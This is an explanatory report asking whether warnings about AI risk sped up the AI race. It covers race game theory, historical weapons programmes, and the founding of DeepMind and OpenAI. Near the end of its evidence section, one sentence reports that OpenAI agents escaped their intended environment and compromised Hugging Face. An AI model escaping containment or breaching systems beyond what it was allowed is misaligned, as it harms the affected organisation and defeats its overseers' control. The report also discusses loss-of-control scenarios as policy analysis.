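# Have warnings about AI sped up the AI race?

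## The claim, the rival explanations and what would count as evidence

Risk advocacy is public argument that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, made to persuade developers, governments or the public to act. It grew out of debates among academics and internet writers around the turn of the century. Advocates worry most about a system that people cannot control. Most versions of the argument concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as capable humans, and superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field. Opponents call the advocates "doomers", a name many advocates dislike, though some use it for want of a better one.

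The advocates have worked hard to publicize their warnings. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade on nonprofits and grants that urged elite institutions to take the risk seriously, and that this created a supply of people who found work in AI labs, universities, think tanks and the federal government. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write in *The Lemoine Effect*, an online companion to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that they hoped the book would alert the world to the danger. The charge against the advocates is that their warnings convinced investors and engineers that something so powerful was worth building, and convinced officials that their own country should have it first.

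A few people come up repeatedly in this report. Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer, founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and has written about superintelligence for more than two decades. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who long worked at Oxford, brought the argument to a wide readership with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Elon Musk signed an open letter on AI safety in 2015 and co-founded OpenAI later that year. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has tweeted that Yudkowsky did more than anyone to accelerate AGI. Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014, and Dario Amodei left OpenAI to co-found Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In his 2024 essay "Situational Awareness", the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner urged America to reach superintelligence before China.

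### Three outcomes

People who say that warnings sped up the AI race may mean that AI of a given capability arrived earlier than it otherwise would have, that companies compete harder, or that states do. Evidence for one of these is often not evidence for the others. For example, a new laboratory that hires researchers away from a rival adds a competitor without necessarily bringing any capability closer. It can still lead both laboratories to test their systems less, because each fears that the other will release first. This incentive to move faster or take less care is called competitive pressure, and it can rise without AI arriving any sooner. Similarly, two governments can bid against each other for chips without changing when the technology arrives.

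The outcomes do reinforce one another, though. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) gives the example of o1, OpenAI's first "reasoning" model, released in September 2024. OpenAI kept its methods quiet, but competitors could tell from the release alone that the approach worked. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek had its own reasoning model, R1, and the rivalry between companies had become international.

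### Three messages

"The warnings" usually means several messages run together: that AI is dangerous, that AI is near and immensely powerful, and that our side must get it first. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, show how much the people who hold them have in common. What they call the dominance doctrine predicts that the first actor to build superintelligence will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could dominate all rivals. The extinction doctrine predicts that humanity will lose control of superintelligence, whoever builds it. Believers in either expect fast progress and enormous power. They part over whether the builders can keep control. (A more sceptical group, under the heading of the replacement doctrine, expects AI to take over much human work without overturning the economic or military order.)

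So a listener can accept most of a warning and then act against its purpose. The claim that AI is dangerous is on its face a reason for caution, but it can also draw people into building AI. Someone who thinks the danger is real, and that others will press on regardless, may decide to get there first and do it more carefully. The claim that AI is near and immensely powerful can lead an investor to see a market or a regulator to see a need for rules. Bostrom himself named the problem in *Information Hazards* (2011). He used the term "attention hazard" for cases where merely drawing attention to a potent idea raises the risk, even if the idea is already in print.

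The argument that "our side must get it first" pushes most directly towards speed. It is the practical conclusion of the race narrative, the claim that companies or states are competing for advanced AI and that one of them will win. Arbel and Tokson think that policymakers who repeat this narrative may turn it into a self-fulfilling prophecy. Each country would see the other's spending as aggression and spend more in response, and the new spending would then look like proof that the race had been real all along. Arbel and Tokson also expect race talk to make companies less cautious, either by putting real pressure on them or by giving them an excuse to neglect safety.

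Fear of AI and fear of China were both in the news in one week of September 2026. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, had posted that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. It also reported that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had said that America could not pause because China would not, and that if China pulled ahead in AI, "nothing else matters". Both men seem to think the stakes are about as high as they could be, but Hubinger fears AI itself and Bessent fears China taking the lead.

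### Two kinds of date, and a world nobody can observe

"AI timeline" can mean either the date a capability actually appears (the arrival date) or the date people expect it to appear (the forecast date). Forecast dates have moved a great deal. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave an even chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. It adds that many people now expect AGI within a decade and a few believe it is already here. This doesn't prove that AI is coming sooner than it otherwise would have, because forecasters may simply be correcting an old mistake.

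Forecasts of when AGI will arrive can change when it arrives. An investor who expects AGI in three years pays for a data centre now, and the data centre makes AGI in three years a little more likely. Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-writers address this in a footnote to AI 2027, their widely read scenario of rapid progress towards superintelligence. The footnote, quoted in *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, says that they are not hoping for a self-fulfilling prophecy and want their forecast to fail. Arrival dates are also hard to pin down because people disagree about what counts as AGI. OpenAI defines it as AI that can outperform humans across most economically valuable work, and Axios reported that by September 2026 the company's leaders were speaking openly of AGI's arrival.

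It is harder to establish what would have happened without the warnings. Nobody can observe that world, and the answer depends heavily on which warnings one imagines removing. Without Yudkowsky, someone else might have made the same case a few years later, since science fiction had long since made thinking machines familiar. But if nobody had given any warnings, it is hard to say who would have founded DeepMind or OpenAI, or whether Google and Microsoft would have spent so heavily on large language models unprompted.

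A documented link between the warnings and an investment doesn't show that the warnings sped up the race. If a founder met an investor at an advocates' conference, the meeting explains that investment, but the founder might have found other money six months later. That delay might also have shrunk with time, since latecomers would have had cheaper chips to work with. The blogger henryaj belongs to effective altruism, a charitable movement that has supplied much of the money and staff for AI safety. In *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, he suspects that the movement helped to build what it feared, but even he concedes that nobody knows what would have happened without it.

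### Landau-Taylor's charge

The accusation had appeared in the general press by June 2024, when Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* (2024) described people who warn of extinction as some of the AI industry's biggest champions. Ben Landau-Taylor (2025) makes the accusation most fully in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, an essay for the magazine *Palladium*. He studies industrial economics at the research firm Bismarck Analysis and has known the advocates' circle for years.

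He begins with the past, arguing that advocates convinced software entrepreneurs that superintelligence is achievable and supremely powerful, and that these entrepreneurs then started companies. He supports this with connections between people: early investors in DeepMind who also gave money to Yudkowsky's cause, a safety conference that Musk and another future OpenAI co-founder attended months before OpenAI began, and years of recruiting in which advocates steered talented young people towards the laboratories.

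He also does not accept that nobody could have known. He writes that in 2013 he asked two leaders of the movement, one of them then the head of MIRI, why their campaign would not simply inspire people to speed up the research. By his account, both already knew the objection and thought it entirely plausible, and neither argued that the benefits would outweigh the risk. He then corrects his own warning. He and others had pictured a sprint against credible foreign projects, on the scale of the Space Race, but the race that came was between American companies competing for profit.

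If advocates convince the US government that AI is the key to humanity's future and too dangerous to leave to private firms, Landau-Taylor expects the government to fund and organise the research for military purposes, as he thinks it has done with every powerful new technology for a century. The same researchers would then continue their work in military laboratories. He also thinks that superintelligence is probably not near, and that delay would be useless anyway because American institutions are in decline. Readers can reject both of these opinions and still accept his charge that the advocates' warnings led to the creation of the AI companies.

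*The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* prompted a lively discussion on LessWrong, a forum where many of the people it criticises write. Several readers replied that they want time for technical work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend, and that this work accumulates whether or not institutions improve. Others said there was no single movement with a single plan, since many policy groups want transparency or more safety research and do not judge their success by how much they delay AI. Readers disagreed about the military prediction. One recalled that fear of this response had kept advocates away from government until two or three years earlier. Another thought government attention would help safety more than capabilities, because safety spending, at roughly $0.1 billion against $200 billion, had far more room to grow.

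A large American military programme would prove Landau-Taylor right only if the advocates' warnings were among the reasons officials started it. In 2024, before his essay appeared, a commission that advises Congress on China had already recommended a project modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, as Rendall and colleagues note.

### Other explanations for the same events

One rival explanation is that industry built the race narrative for its own purposes. The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* attributes talk of a US–China arms race since the mid-2010s mainly to industry-motivated actors fighting regulation. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces such talk from Mark Zuckerberg's Senate testimony in 2018 to OpenAI's policy requests under President Trump.

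Another possibility is that AI would have come anyway. For at least a decade, deep learning systems have performed better when given more data and computing power. On this view, some company would have pursued those gains for profit, and the advocates had much more effect on who built the systems than on when they were built.

It is also possible that warnings restrain the race more than they speed it up. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that after senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic voiced alarm in September 2026, Representative Ted Lieu renewed his push for an AI kill switch, and Senator Bernie Sanders, who had already proposed a ban on superintelligence, called senators to a briefing on the dangers.

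The charge and these rival accounts can all be partly true. Advocates might have caused one laboratory to start a year earlier, lobbyists might have persuaded Washington to treat AI as a race with China, and later warnings might have restored some caution.

### What each kind of evidence could show

Mathematical models of races can show when belief in a great prize, or news of a rival's progress, makes contestants hurry or cut corners, but not whether AI companies meet the models' assumptions. Earlier weapons programmes show that alarm about a rival can start a real programme, but there are few such cases, and a secret wartime bomb project differs a good deal from a company selling subscriptions.

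The best evidence of why companies were founded is what their founders wrote at the time, especially in private messages that courts later made public. These records can show that a founder read Bostrom, believed him and gave that as a reason for acting, but not what the founder would have done otherwise. Later testimony needs more care, because founders look better if they say they started a company out of concern for humanity rather than for money. Grants, hiring records and published methods can show how much funding, staff and technical knowledge the advocates supplied, but not whether the companies could have got these elsewhere.

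Influence on policy documents is best studied by process tracing, which means following papers, people and dates from a supposed cause to its effect. An official who cites an essay, or repeats its unusual phrases, probably took something from it. The link is weaker if officials made the same argument before the essay appeared. The same method can show who spread the race narrative and when, but whoever does the tracing may have a stake in the answer. Transformer, which published an article on the narrative, discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has also paid for much AI safety work. The article attributes the narrative mainly to industry, but it also describes how groups with Open Philanthropy money influenced the Biden administration's thinking.

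Chinese plans, budgets and computing projects can show whether Beijing is in the race that American officials describe. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If China later changed course, the timing might show whether it was responding to American actions, American statements or its own economic needs.

The actions companies and legislatures took after public calls to slow down are easy to date but hard to interpret, because the calls and the actions may have a common cause. In September 2026, for example, lawmakers had just heard researchers' warnings, but they had also learned that OpenAI agents had escaped their intended environment and compromised the AI company Hugging Face. Experiments avoid this problem because researchers can give a warning to some people at random and withhold it from the rest. However, most subjects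 are members of the public filling in a questionnaire, while the claim is about a small number of founders, investors and officials.

Measurements of AI progress could show whether capabilities improved faster after the warnings spread. A sudden acceleration would be consistent with the warnings having sped up the race, but equally consistent with cheaper chips or a better algorithm having done so. Steady progress would not show that the warnings had no effect, because progress might have slowed without them.

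## What race models and earlier weapons programmes predict

Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Political scientists used it during the Cold War to study arms races, and researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, later applied it to AI. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled how much safety a team would give up to build powerful AI first. Several later models build on theirs.

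### A leader with a rival close behind

In this model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Only the winner's safety level matters, because no other team gets to switch on its AI.

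Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own.

In a race between two teams that know each other's capabilities, the leader has an advantage of Δ. The leader would like to be careful, but if it is too careful, the second team can win by being reckless. If the leader chooses safety level s, the second team must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ to overtake. Its chance of success, and so its payoff, is then also just below s − Δ. If it accepts defeat instead, its payoff is s(1 − e), where s is the leader's chance of success and 1 − e is what that success is worth to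 the second team. The two payoffs are equal when s = Δ/e, which is the highest safety level the leader can choose without tempting the second team to race.

For example, suppose Δ is 0.2 and e is 0.4. The leader can then choose a safety level of 0.5, which means a 50% chance of disaster. The second team could win by dropping its safety to 0.3, but it would gain nothing by doing so, because winning would be worth 0.3 to it and letting the leader win is worth 0.5 × 0.6, which is also 0.3. If e rises to 1, a rival's success is worth nothing to the second team. If the leader stayed at 0.5, the second team would therefore drop to 0.3 for a 30% chance of success. To prevent this, the leader has to cut its safety to 0.2, which raises the chance of disaster to 80%. The teams' capabilities and information are the same as before, so the extra risk comes only from their minding losing more.

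Armstrong and colleagues compare three states of knowledge: teams know everyone's capability, or only their own, or nobody's, including their own. Not knowing one's own capability sounds odd, but they thought it close to the real position of AI researchers in 2013, who knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. With two teams at maximum enmity and capabilities anywhere between 0 and 2, their formulas give no risk of disaster when nobody knows anything. The risk is 33% when each team knows only its own capability, and about 42% when both know everything. A leader who can see a rival close behind has to cut safety sharply, while a leader who can't see the gap has no such reason. (The order can change. When enmity is low and skill counts for little, full information can be safer than private information.)

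### What a warning could change

A speech that persuades officials they could not live with a Chinese victory raises e, and a book that inspires somebody to found another laboratory raises n. In the example with full information, adding a third team raises the chance of disaster from 42% to 53%. The new laboratory may also narrow Δ by hiring away the leader's staff, and publicity about each company's progress moves everyone towards full information. The remaining parameter is the range of capabilities, which determines how much skill matters relative to risk-taking. Armstrong and colleagues think it depends mostly on the technology, though funders could favour lines of research in which skimping on safety gains little.

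Every team in this model already knows that its chance of causing a disaster is 1 − s and weighs it correctly, so a warning cannot teach it anything about the danger. This leaves out the main thing risk advocates hope to achieve. A team that thought precautions were pointless would drop them all, since they only slow it down, and a warning that changed its mind would make the race safer. The model can therefore show how talk of a race does harm, but not how a warning about the danger could do good.

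The model also doesn't include time. The scores determine who finishes first but not when, so the results are relevant to competitive pressure but not to the arrival date.

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a later model of races between states, the country that is behind may deploy a technology before learning how to make it safe. It does so if the two countries are bitter enemies and it is fairly close to the leader. If they are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is weak, it waits. Between bitter enemies, the shared risk falls once the laggard catches up, whereas in the Armstrong model a smaller gap makes the leader less careful. So it is hard to say whether a warning that helps a weaker competitor catch up would make a disaster more likely. Both models imply that greater hostility between the competitors would make one more likely.

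### Two kinds of game

Bessent's argument that America could not pause because China would not has the form of a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both held back. Promises to hold back mean little, because each side would gain by breaking its own. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does, and races only because it fears that the other will.

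Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence would be a trust dilemma. They accept the assumptions of those who support racing, that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage and that states care above all about survival. But on those assumptions, a state that races gives its rivals a reason to attack before it finishes. It also risks losing control of a system that can defeat a superpower, and it gives the people who run the project enough power to end democracy at home. A state that took these risks seriously would prefer that nobody build superintelligence.

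*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) starts from a prisoner's dilemma and changes its payoffs one at a time. It first lowers the value of both sides racing, because of the catastrophes that might cause. It then lowers the value of racing alone, arguing that a small lead is unlikely to bring domination when rivals can steal a model or sabotage a data centre. The table gives the payoffs to one side (higher is better), with those of Katzke and Futerman for comparison.

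| | Both hold back | Only this side races | Both race | Only the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| The same game after both changes | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Trust dilemma in Katzke and Futerman | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The middle row is a weaker case for restraint than it looks, because a side never does worse by racing. It gets the same as it would by holding back if the rival is restrained, and more if the rival races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore also need to claim that cooperation has benefits of its own, such as joint work on safety techniques, and that a country that races makes its rival more likely to race. In the bottom row, each side does have a good reason to hold back if the other will, but the numbers only illustrate an argument, and anyone who thinks the dangers are small will reject them.

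In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) work out when the race is a prisoner's dilemma and when mutual restraint can be stable. The first of two countries to build AGI gets a payoff of A and the other gets B. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger. A country that keeps to a normal pace while the other accelerates wins with probability x, which is less than one half. Accelerating alone therefore gains a country (0.5 − x)(A − B), before subtracting c. If this gain is larger than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, holding back together is stable, but so is racing together.

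Suppose that A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25, so that a country gains 2 by accelerating alone. If both countries put the harm from the danger at 1, they will race. A warning that persuades both to put it at 3 makes restraint possible, provided each trusts the other. But suppose the same warning also persuades them that AGI would be worth 22 to whoever built it first. The gain from accelerating alone is now 5, so they are back in a prisoner's dilemma, even though both put the harm three times as high as before. Much of the disagreement over risk advocacy is about whether officials and founders learned from it that AGI is dangerous or that building it first is valuable.

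The message that AGI is near can affect different countries in opposite ways. Abraham and colleagues also describe a version of the model in which the countries choose again in every round until AGI appears. The sooner they expect it, the less the ordinary profits of AI matter to them in the meantime, and the more the final prize and danger do. Short forecasts therefore make a country harder to restrain if the prize already matters more to it than the danger, and easier to restrain if the danger matters more.

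*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) extends the Armstrong model so that losing control can do more harm than winning would do good. Two states choose between a pause and a race that carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If the states are level, the winner takes everything, and a small lead counts for a lot, then the formulas imply that a state will join a mutual pause once it thinks losing control would be about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory would be good. For it to pause while its rival races, that ratio would have to be almost 9. Between those values, each state's choice depends on whether it trusts the other.

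Roussel and colleagues also find that a pause becomes more attractive when the states are less sure that superintelligence can be built, with the two thresholds dropping to about 0.8 and 2.2. The parameter they change measures how much luck decides the race, and reading it as doubt about feasibility is their interpretation. The finding is awkward for risk advocates, who have usually argued both that superintelligence is dangerous, which makes a pause more attractive, and that it is achievable, which makes a pause less attractive.

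The paper argues that the perceived danger has been rising since 2023, and that a pause may be closer to states' self-interest than critics assume. Its evidence is open letters, opinion polls and safety summits, which show that people are worried but not how much officials would give up to win. Two of its writers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be done safely.

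### How talk of a race can start one

In all the trust games, a state races if it expects its rival to race, so talk of a race can start one even if neither the technology nor what the rival wants has changed. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh drew attention to this early, in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). They distinguished the risks of an actual race from the risks of race rhetoric, and warned that both could encourage people to cut corners on safety and governance or make conflict more likely. They thought the rhetoric had some basis, because research groups were already competing for a small pool of talent and China had announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI.

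Rendall and colleagues fear that American talk of a race might goad China into one. They compare today's lobbying by technology companies to earlier episodes in which groups that had inside information and stood to gain from confrontation exaggerated a foreign threat. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write that a country actually starting to race may convince its opponent that racing is the only protection against domination, or that mutual restraint was never possible. A payoff table can't test this claim because it concerns what the opponent believes.

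In international relations, securitisation means presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that exceptional measures seem justified. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and others developed the theory in the 1990s. In their account, the speaker names something that must survive, and the audience decides whether to accept the claim. People who warn about AI risk say humanity's survival is at stake. A government may accept that survival is at stake but think of the nation's survival instead, and then respond with a crash programme as its exceptional measure.

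The political scientist Nathan Sears was puzzled by why states so rarely treat dangers to all of humanity as matters of national survival, since no nation can outlive the human race. Katzke and Futerman, who quote him, think the answer is simple. Suppose American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence they build, and a 20% chance that China will build one if they don't. If they regard Chinese domination as no better than extinction, they will build it even though they believe the warning about losing control. A more frightening warning could stop them by raising their estimate of that risk above 20%, while louder talk about a Chinese programme would raise their estimate of China's chances and make them more confident in their decision to build.

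Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Those policymakers will neglect the danger of losing control of it, but they will also have no reason to bomb a rival's data centres. If warnings convinced them that superintelligence was a real prospect, they might support safety rules, or they might start to consider a preventive strike.

Governments also have less reason to race if winning would bring a smaller advantage than people think. In a RAND collection, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), James Fearon argues that nuclear powers could protect their deterrents with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to defeat. Sarah Kreps goes further and argues that developing AGI faster could make relations between the powers more stable. If Fearon is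 right, advocates who stressed the overwhelming power of superintelligence gave governments a mistaken and dangerous reason to race.

### The German bomb that never came

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, drafted by the physicist Leo Szilard, to warn President Roosevelt that uranium might yield extremely powerful bombs and that Germany had stopped selling ore from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized. This episode is the most famous case of scientists' alarm about a rival leading to a weapons programme.

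Einstein's letter to Roosevelt had less effect than its fame suggests. Roosevelt set up a committee, which provided $6,000 for a first round of experiments, and the American effort stayed small for two years. A 1941 British report then changed minds in Washington. It grew out of calculations by Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham who had independently worked out that a bomb was practical and also feared that Germany would build one first. Roosevelt would probably have heard the same warning even if Einstein had not signed the letter.

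The fear that Germany would build an atomic bomb was sincere but mistaken. In 1942 the German army concluded that its physicists could not produce a bomb in time to affect the war. In November 1944 Allied investigators in Strasbourg found papers showing how little progress the Germans had made. The Manhattan Project continued anyway. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos soon afterwards because the reason for his work had gone, but almost all his colleagues stayed. Einstein told *Newsweek* in 1947 that he would have done nothing had he known that the Germans would fail.

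Mateusz, a writer for the research group Convergence Analysis, calls the Manhattan Project and the space race the two clearest examples of a great power provoking its rival to respond. The dates complicate the first example slightly, because the Soviet programme began before Hiroshima. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that the West was probably working on a bomb in secret. A small Soviet programme was under way by 1943, with help from spies. But Stalin gave it priority over almost everything else only after Hiroshima, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

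So fear of a rival can start a programme even if the rival is hardly trying, and the programme can continue after the fear has gone and create a real competitor. The atomic bomb differs from AI in two large ways. First, Einstein and Szilard wanted their government to look into a bomb, whereas most AI risk advocates want restraint, so an essay like Aschenbrenner's is the closer match. Second, only a government at war would have paid for an atomic bomb in 1942, whereas AI has customers and investors who might have paid for much of it without any alarm.

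### The missile gap

After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, American officials began to fear that it was also far ahead in long-range missiles. In 1958 the intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 by the early 1960s. The air force, which would operate any American missiles built in response, gave higher figures than the other services. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories turned out rockets like sausages, and John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on closing the missile gap.

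After photographs from the first spy satellites came in, the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers by September 1961. The true number was probably four. Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had already told reporters in February that there was no missile gap. The administration expanded its missile programme anyway and ended up with 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The Soviet Union built up its own force during the 1960s and overtook the American total around the end of the decade.

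This fits the pattern Rendall and colleagues describe, in which people with inside information and an interest in the answer inflate a threat. It also goes against a prediction one might draw from the Armstrong model, that a leader will relax once better information about its rival shows that its lead is comfortable. America got that information and did not relax. By then contracts, election promises and the air force's plans were all in place. The Soviet build-up is weaker evidence that America goaded its rival, because having to back down in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 gave Soviet leaders another strong motive.

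The missile gap is relevant to claims about China but hardly relevant to warnings that AI itself is dangerous, because both governments already believed that missiles mattered. Governments could also use satellites to count launch pads, but they have no equally good measure of how close a rival is to superintelligence.

### A memo from Kabul

The clearest evidence that a warning can spread a dangerous idea comes from al-Qaeda. In late 2001 the *Wall Street Journal* reporter Alan Cullison bought a computer in Kabul that had belonged to the group's leaders. It contained a memo from April 1999 in which Ayman al-Zawahiri, later the leader of al-Qaeda, discussed chemical and biological weapons. He wrote that his side had become aware of them only when the enemy drew attention to them by repeatedly saying how easy they were to make from simple materials.

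American officials had been saying so. In 1997 the defence secretary, William Cohen, held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television and said that this much anthrax could kill half the people in a city. There is no evidence that al-Zawahiri saw the broadcast, but it is the kind of statement he described. Al-Qaeda went on to recruit scientists and set up a laboratory in Afghanistan. The American invasion ended the work, and as far as anyone knows, the group had not yet obtained a strain of anthrax it could use as a weapon.

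This is what Bostrom called an attention hazard. The evidence is unusually good because al-Zawahiri was writing privately to a colleague and had no reason to flatter or blame the people who gave the warnings. Founders of AI companies have rarely been so frank. Al-Zawahiri might still have got the idea elsewhere, since newspapers worldwide had reported the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo's 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway.

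Al-Zawahiri also wanted the harm that the officials feared, so the danger itself attracted him. Hardly anyone who builds AI wants it to kill people, so a founder drawn in by a warning that superintelligence could kill people must be attracted by something else in the message. Warnings can still spread attention to AI in the same way, but they also give a founder a reason to be careful, which a warning about anthrax did not give al-Qaeda.

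### When scientists stopped

The best-known case of restraint after a warning comes from molecular biology. In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice genes from one organism into another. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in animals into a common gut bacterium, but dropped the plan after colleagues objected. In July 1974 he and other leading researchers published a letter asking scientists everywhere to suspend certain experiments, and biologists largely complied. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar, California, and agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter containment for riskier experiments. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them within a few years as the feared accidents did not happen.

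The warning didn't stop the research, and it may even have protected the field from harsher laws. Enmity, in the Armstrong model's sense, was low, because a biologist whose rival cloned a gene first lost only some credit and perhaps a prize. There were also few laboratories, and many depended on a single government agency for their money, so the agency could enforce its rules by threatening to withdraw grants. The pause was short, and scientists had a fair idea of what they needed to learn during it. AI companies have private money, much larger sums at stake, and no agreement on what would count as safe. The closest match to Asilomar is probably AI research before about 2012, when most of it was still done in universities.

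The biologists at Asilomar could also bind only themselves. Abraham and colleagues cite the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 as a case of adversaries restraining themselves because they recognised a shared danger. The United States had already given up its offensive programme in 1969. But the Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, in which its scientists tried to use the new genetic techniques. The treaty had no inspections, and Western governments did not grasp the scale of the deception until a senior Soviet scientist defected in 1989. In the models' terms, one side raced while the other held back, and the side that held back was not harmed even though it found out late. A government could not safely take that chance if it believed a rival's secret project would give the rival a decisive strategic advantage.

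Nuclear rivals showed some restraint under harsher conditions. *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, argues that the superpowers agreed to cut their arsenals for pragmatic reasons, and that the same logic could make an AI race less dangerous. Rendall and colleagues note that, without any treaty, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which stop anyone from using a nuclear weapon without authorisation, because an unauthorised Soviet launch would also have harmed Americans. They think governments have the same reason to share methods for keeping AI under control. Sharing this information made nuclear weapons safer but did not slow the race to build more of them.

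## What founders and court records say about DeepMind and OpenAI

Critics who say warnings about AI helped create the industry usually point to DeepMind and OpenAI. The evidence is uneven. The story of DeepMind's first investment rests mostly on interviews given years later. OpenAI's founders discussed their plans by email at the time, and many of those emails became public because Musk sued the company in 2024 and took the case to trial in 2026.

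### How DeepMind found its first investor

Hassabis, a former chess prodigy and video game designer with a doctorate in neuroscience, founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman to build AGI. That August, he and Legg spoke in San Francisco at the Singularity Summit, a yearly conference that Yudkowsky's institute ran and the investor Peter Thiel helped fund. The conference programme lists their talks, but the account of what happened next comes from people's later recollections.

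In *Ego, fear and money*, a New York Times history based on more than 80 interviews, Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023) report that Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis to Thiel. Hassabis told them that he had prepared for the meeting for a year and planned to win Thiel over by talking about chess. He got his chance at a cocktail party in Thiel's San Francisco house, which had a chessboard in the living room. Thiel and his venture capital firm soon invested £1.4 million, then about $2.25 million, becoming DeepMind's first major investors. LittleSis, a database of ties between powerful people, places the meeting at the Summit itself. Both accounts could be right if the party was for people attending the conference, but that is an inference.

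Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a large donor to AI safety, also invested in DeepMind through his fund, which joined the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company. Some accounts name him as one of the original backers, but he says he took no part in the first round.

Yudkowsky's introduction is well documented, but nothing suggests that Thiel invested because he feared AI. A LessWrong book review of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 history of DeepMind, reports that Thiel was comfortable with the investment partly because so few others would have made it. By late 2012 he had stopped investing because he thought AI had become too expensive and too mainstream. Hassabis did not get his ambition from the advocates. Mallaby writes that Hassabis was "never part of the Singularity crowd", although he shared its belief that a single project offered the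 best chance of safe AI.

Legg was closer to the advocates. In a 2011 interview on LessWrong, he named AI as his number one risk for the century, and he kept building it. Suleyman has told the Times he sees no contradiction in this, because the aim was to reduce AI's harms without giving up its benefits.

### Musk's alarm and Google's purchase

Hassabis met Musk around 2012, at a conference that Thiel's fund organised, and later visited him at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. According to Metz and colleagues, Musk explained over lunch that he wanted to colonise Mars in case something went wrong on Earth. Hassabis replied that this would work only if superintelligent machines did not follow people there. Musk had not thought of that and was speechless. He soon invested in DeepMind to be closer to the technology.

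If this recollection is accurate, Musk's alarm came at least partly from a man who was building AGI and looking for investors, about two years before Bostrom published *Superintelligence*. In August 2014 Musk recommended the book on Twitter and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. That is good evidence that Bostrom reinforced his fear, but Musk had already invested in an AI company by then.

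According to the book review, Musk boasted about the investment to Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, and this possibly helped to prompt Google's purchase of DeepMind. Page was also interested because he had seen DeepMind's software teach itself to play Atari games. Facebook offered the founders more money, but it would not accept their conditions that nobody use the technology for military purposes and that an independent board oversee any AGI. Google agreed to both and paid $650 million in 2014. Musk had tried to buy DeepMind himself, and he resented losing it.

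### From Puerto Rico to the first emails

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute held a private conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI. The attendees included Musk, Bostrom, Yudkowsky, the founders of DeepMind, and Ilya Sutskever, a Google researcher who co-founded OpenAI that December. Many of them signed an open letter calling for research on making AI safe and beneficial, and Musk gave the institute $10 million to fund that research.

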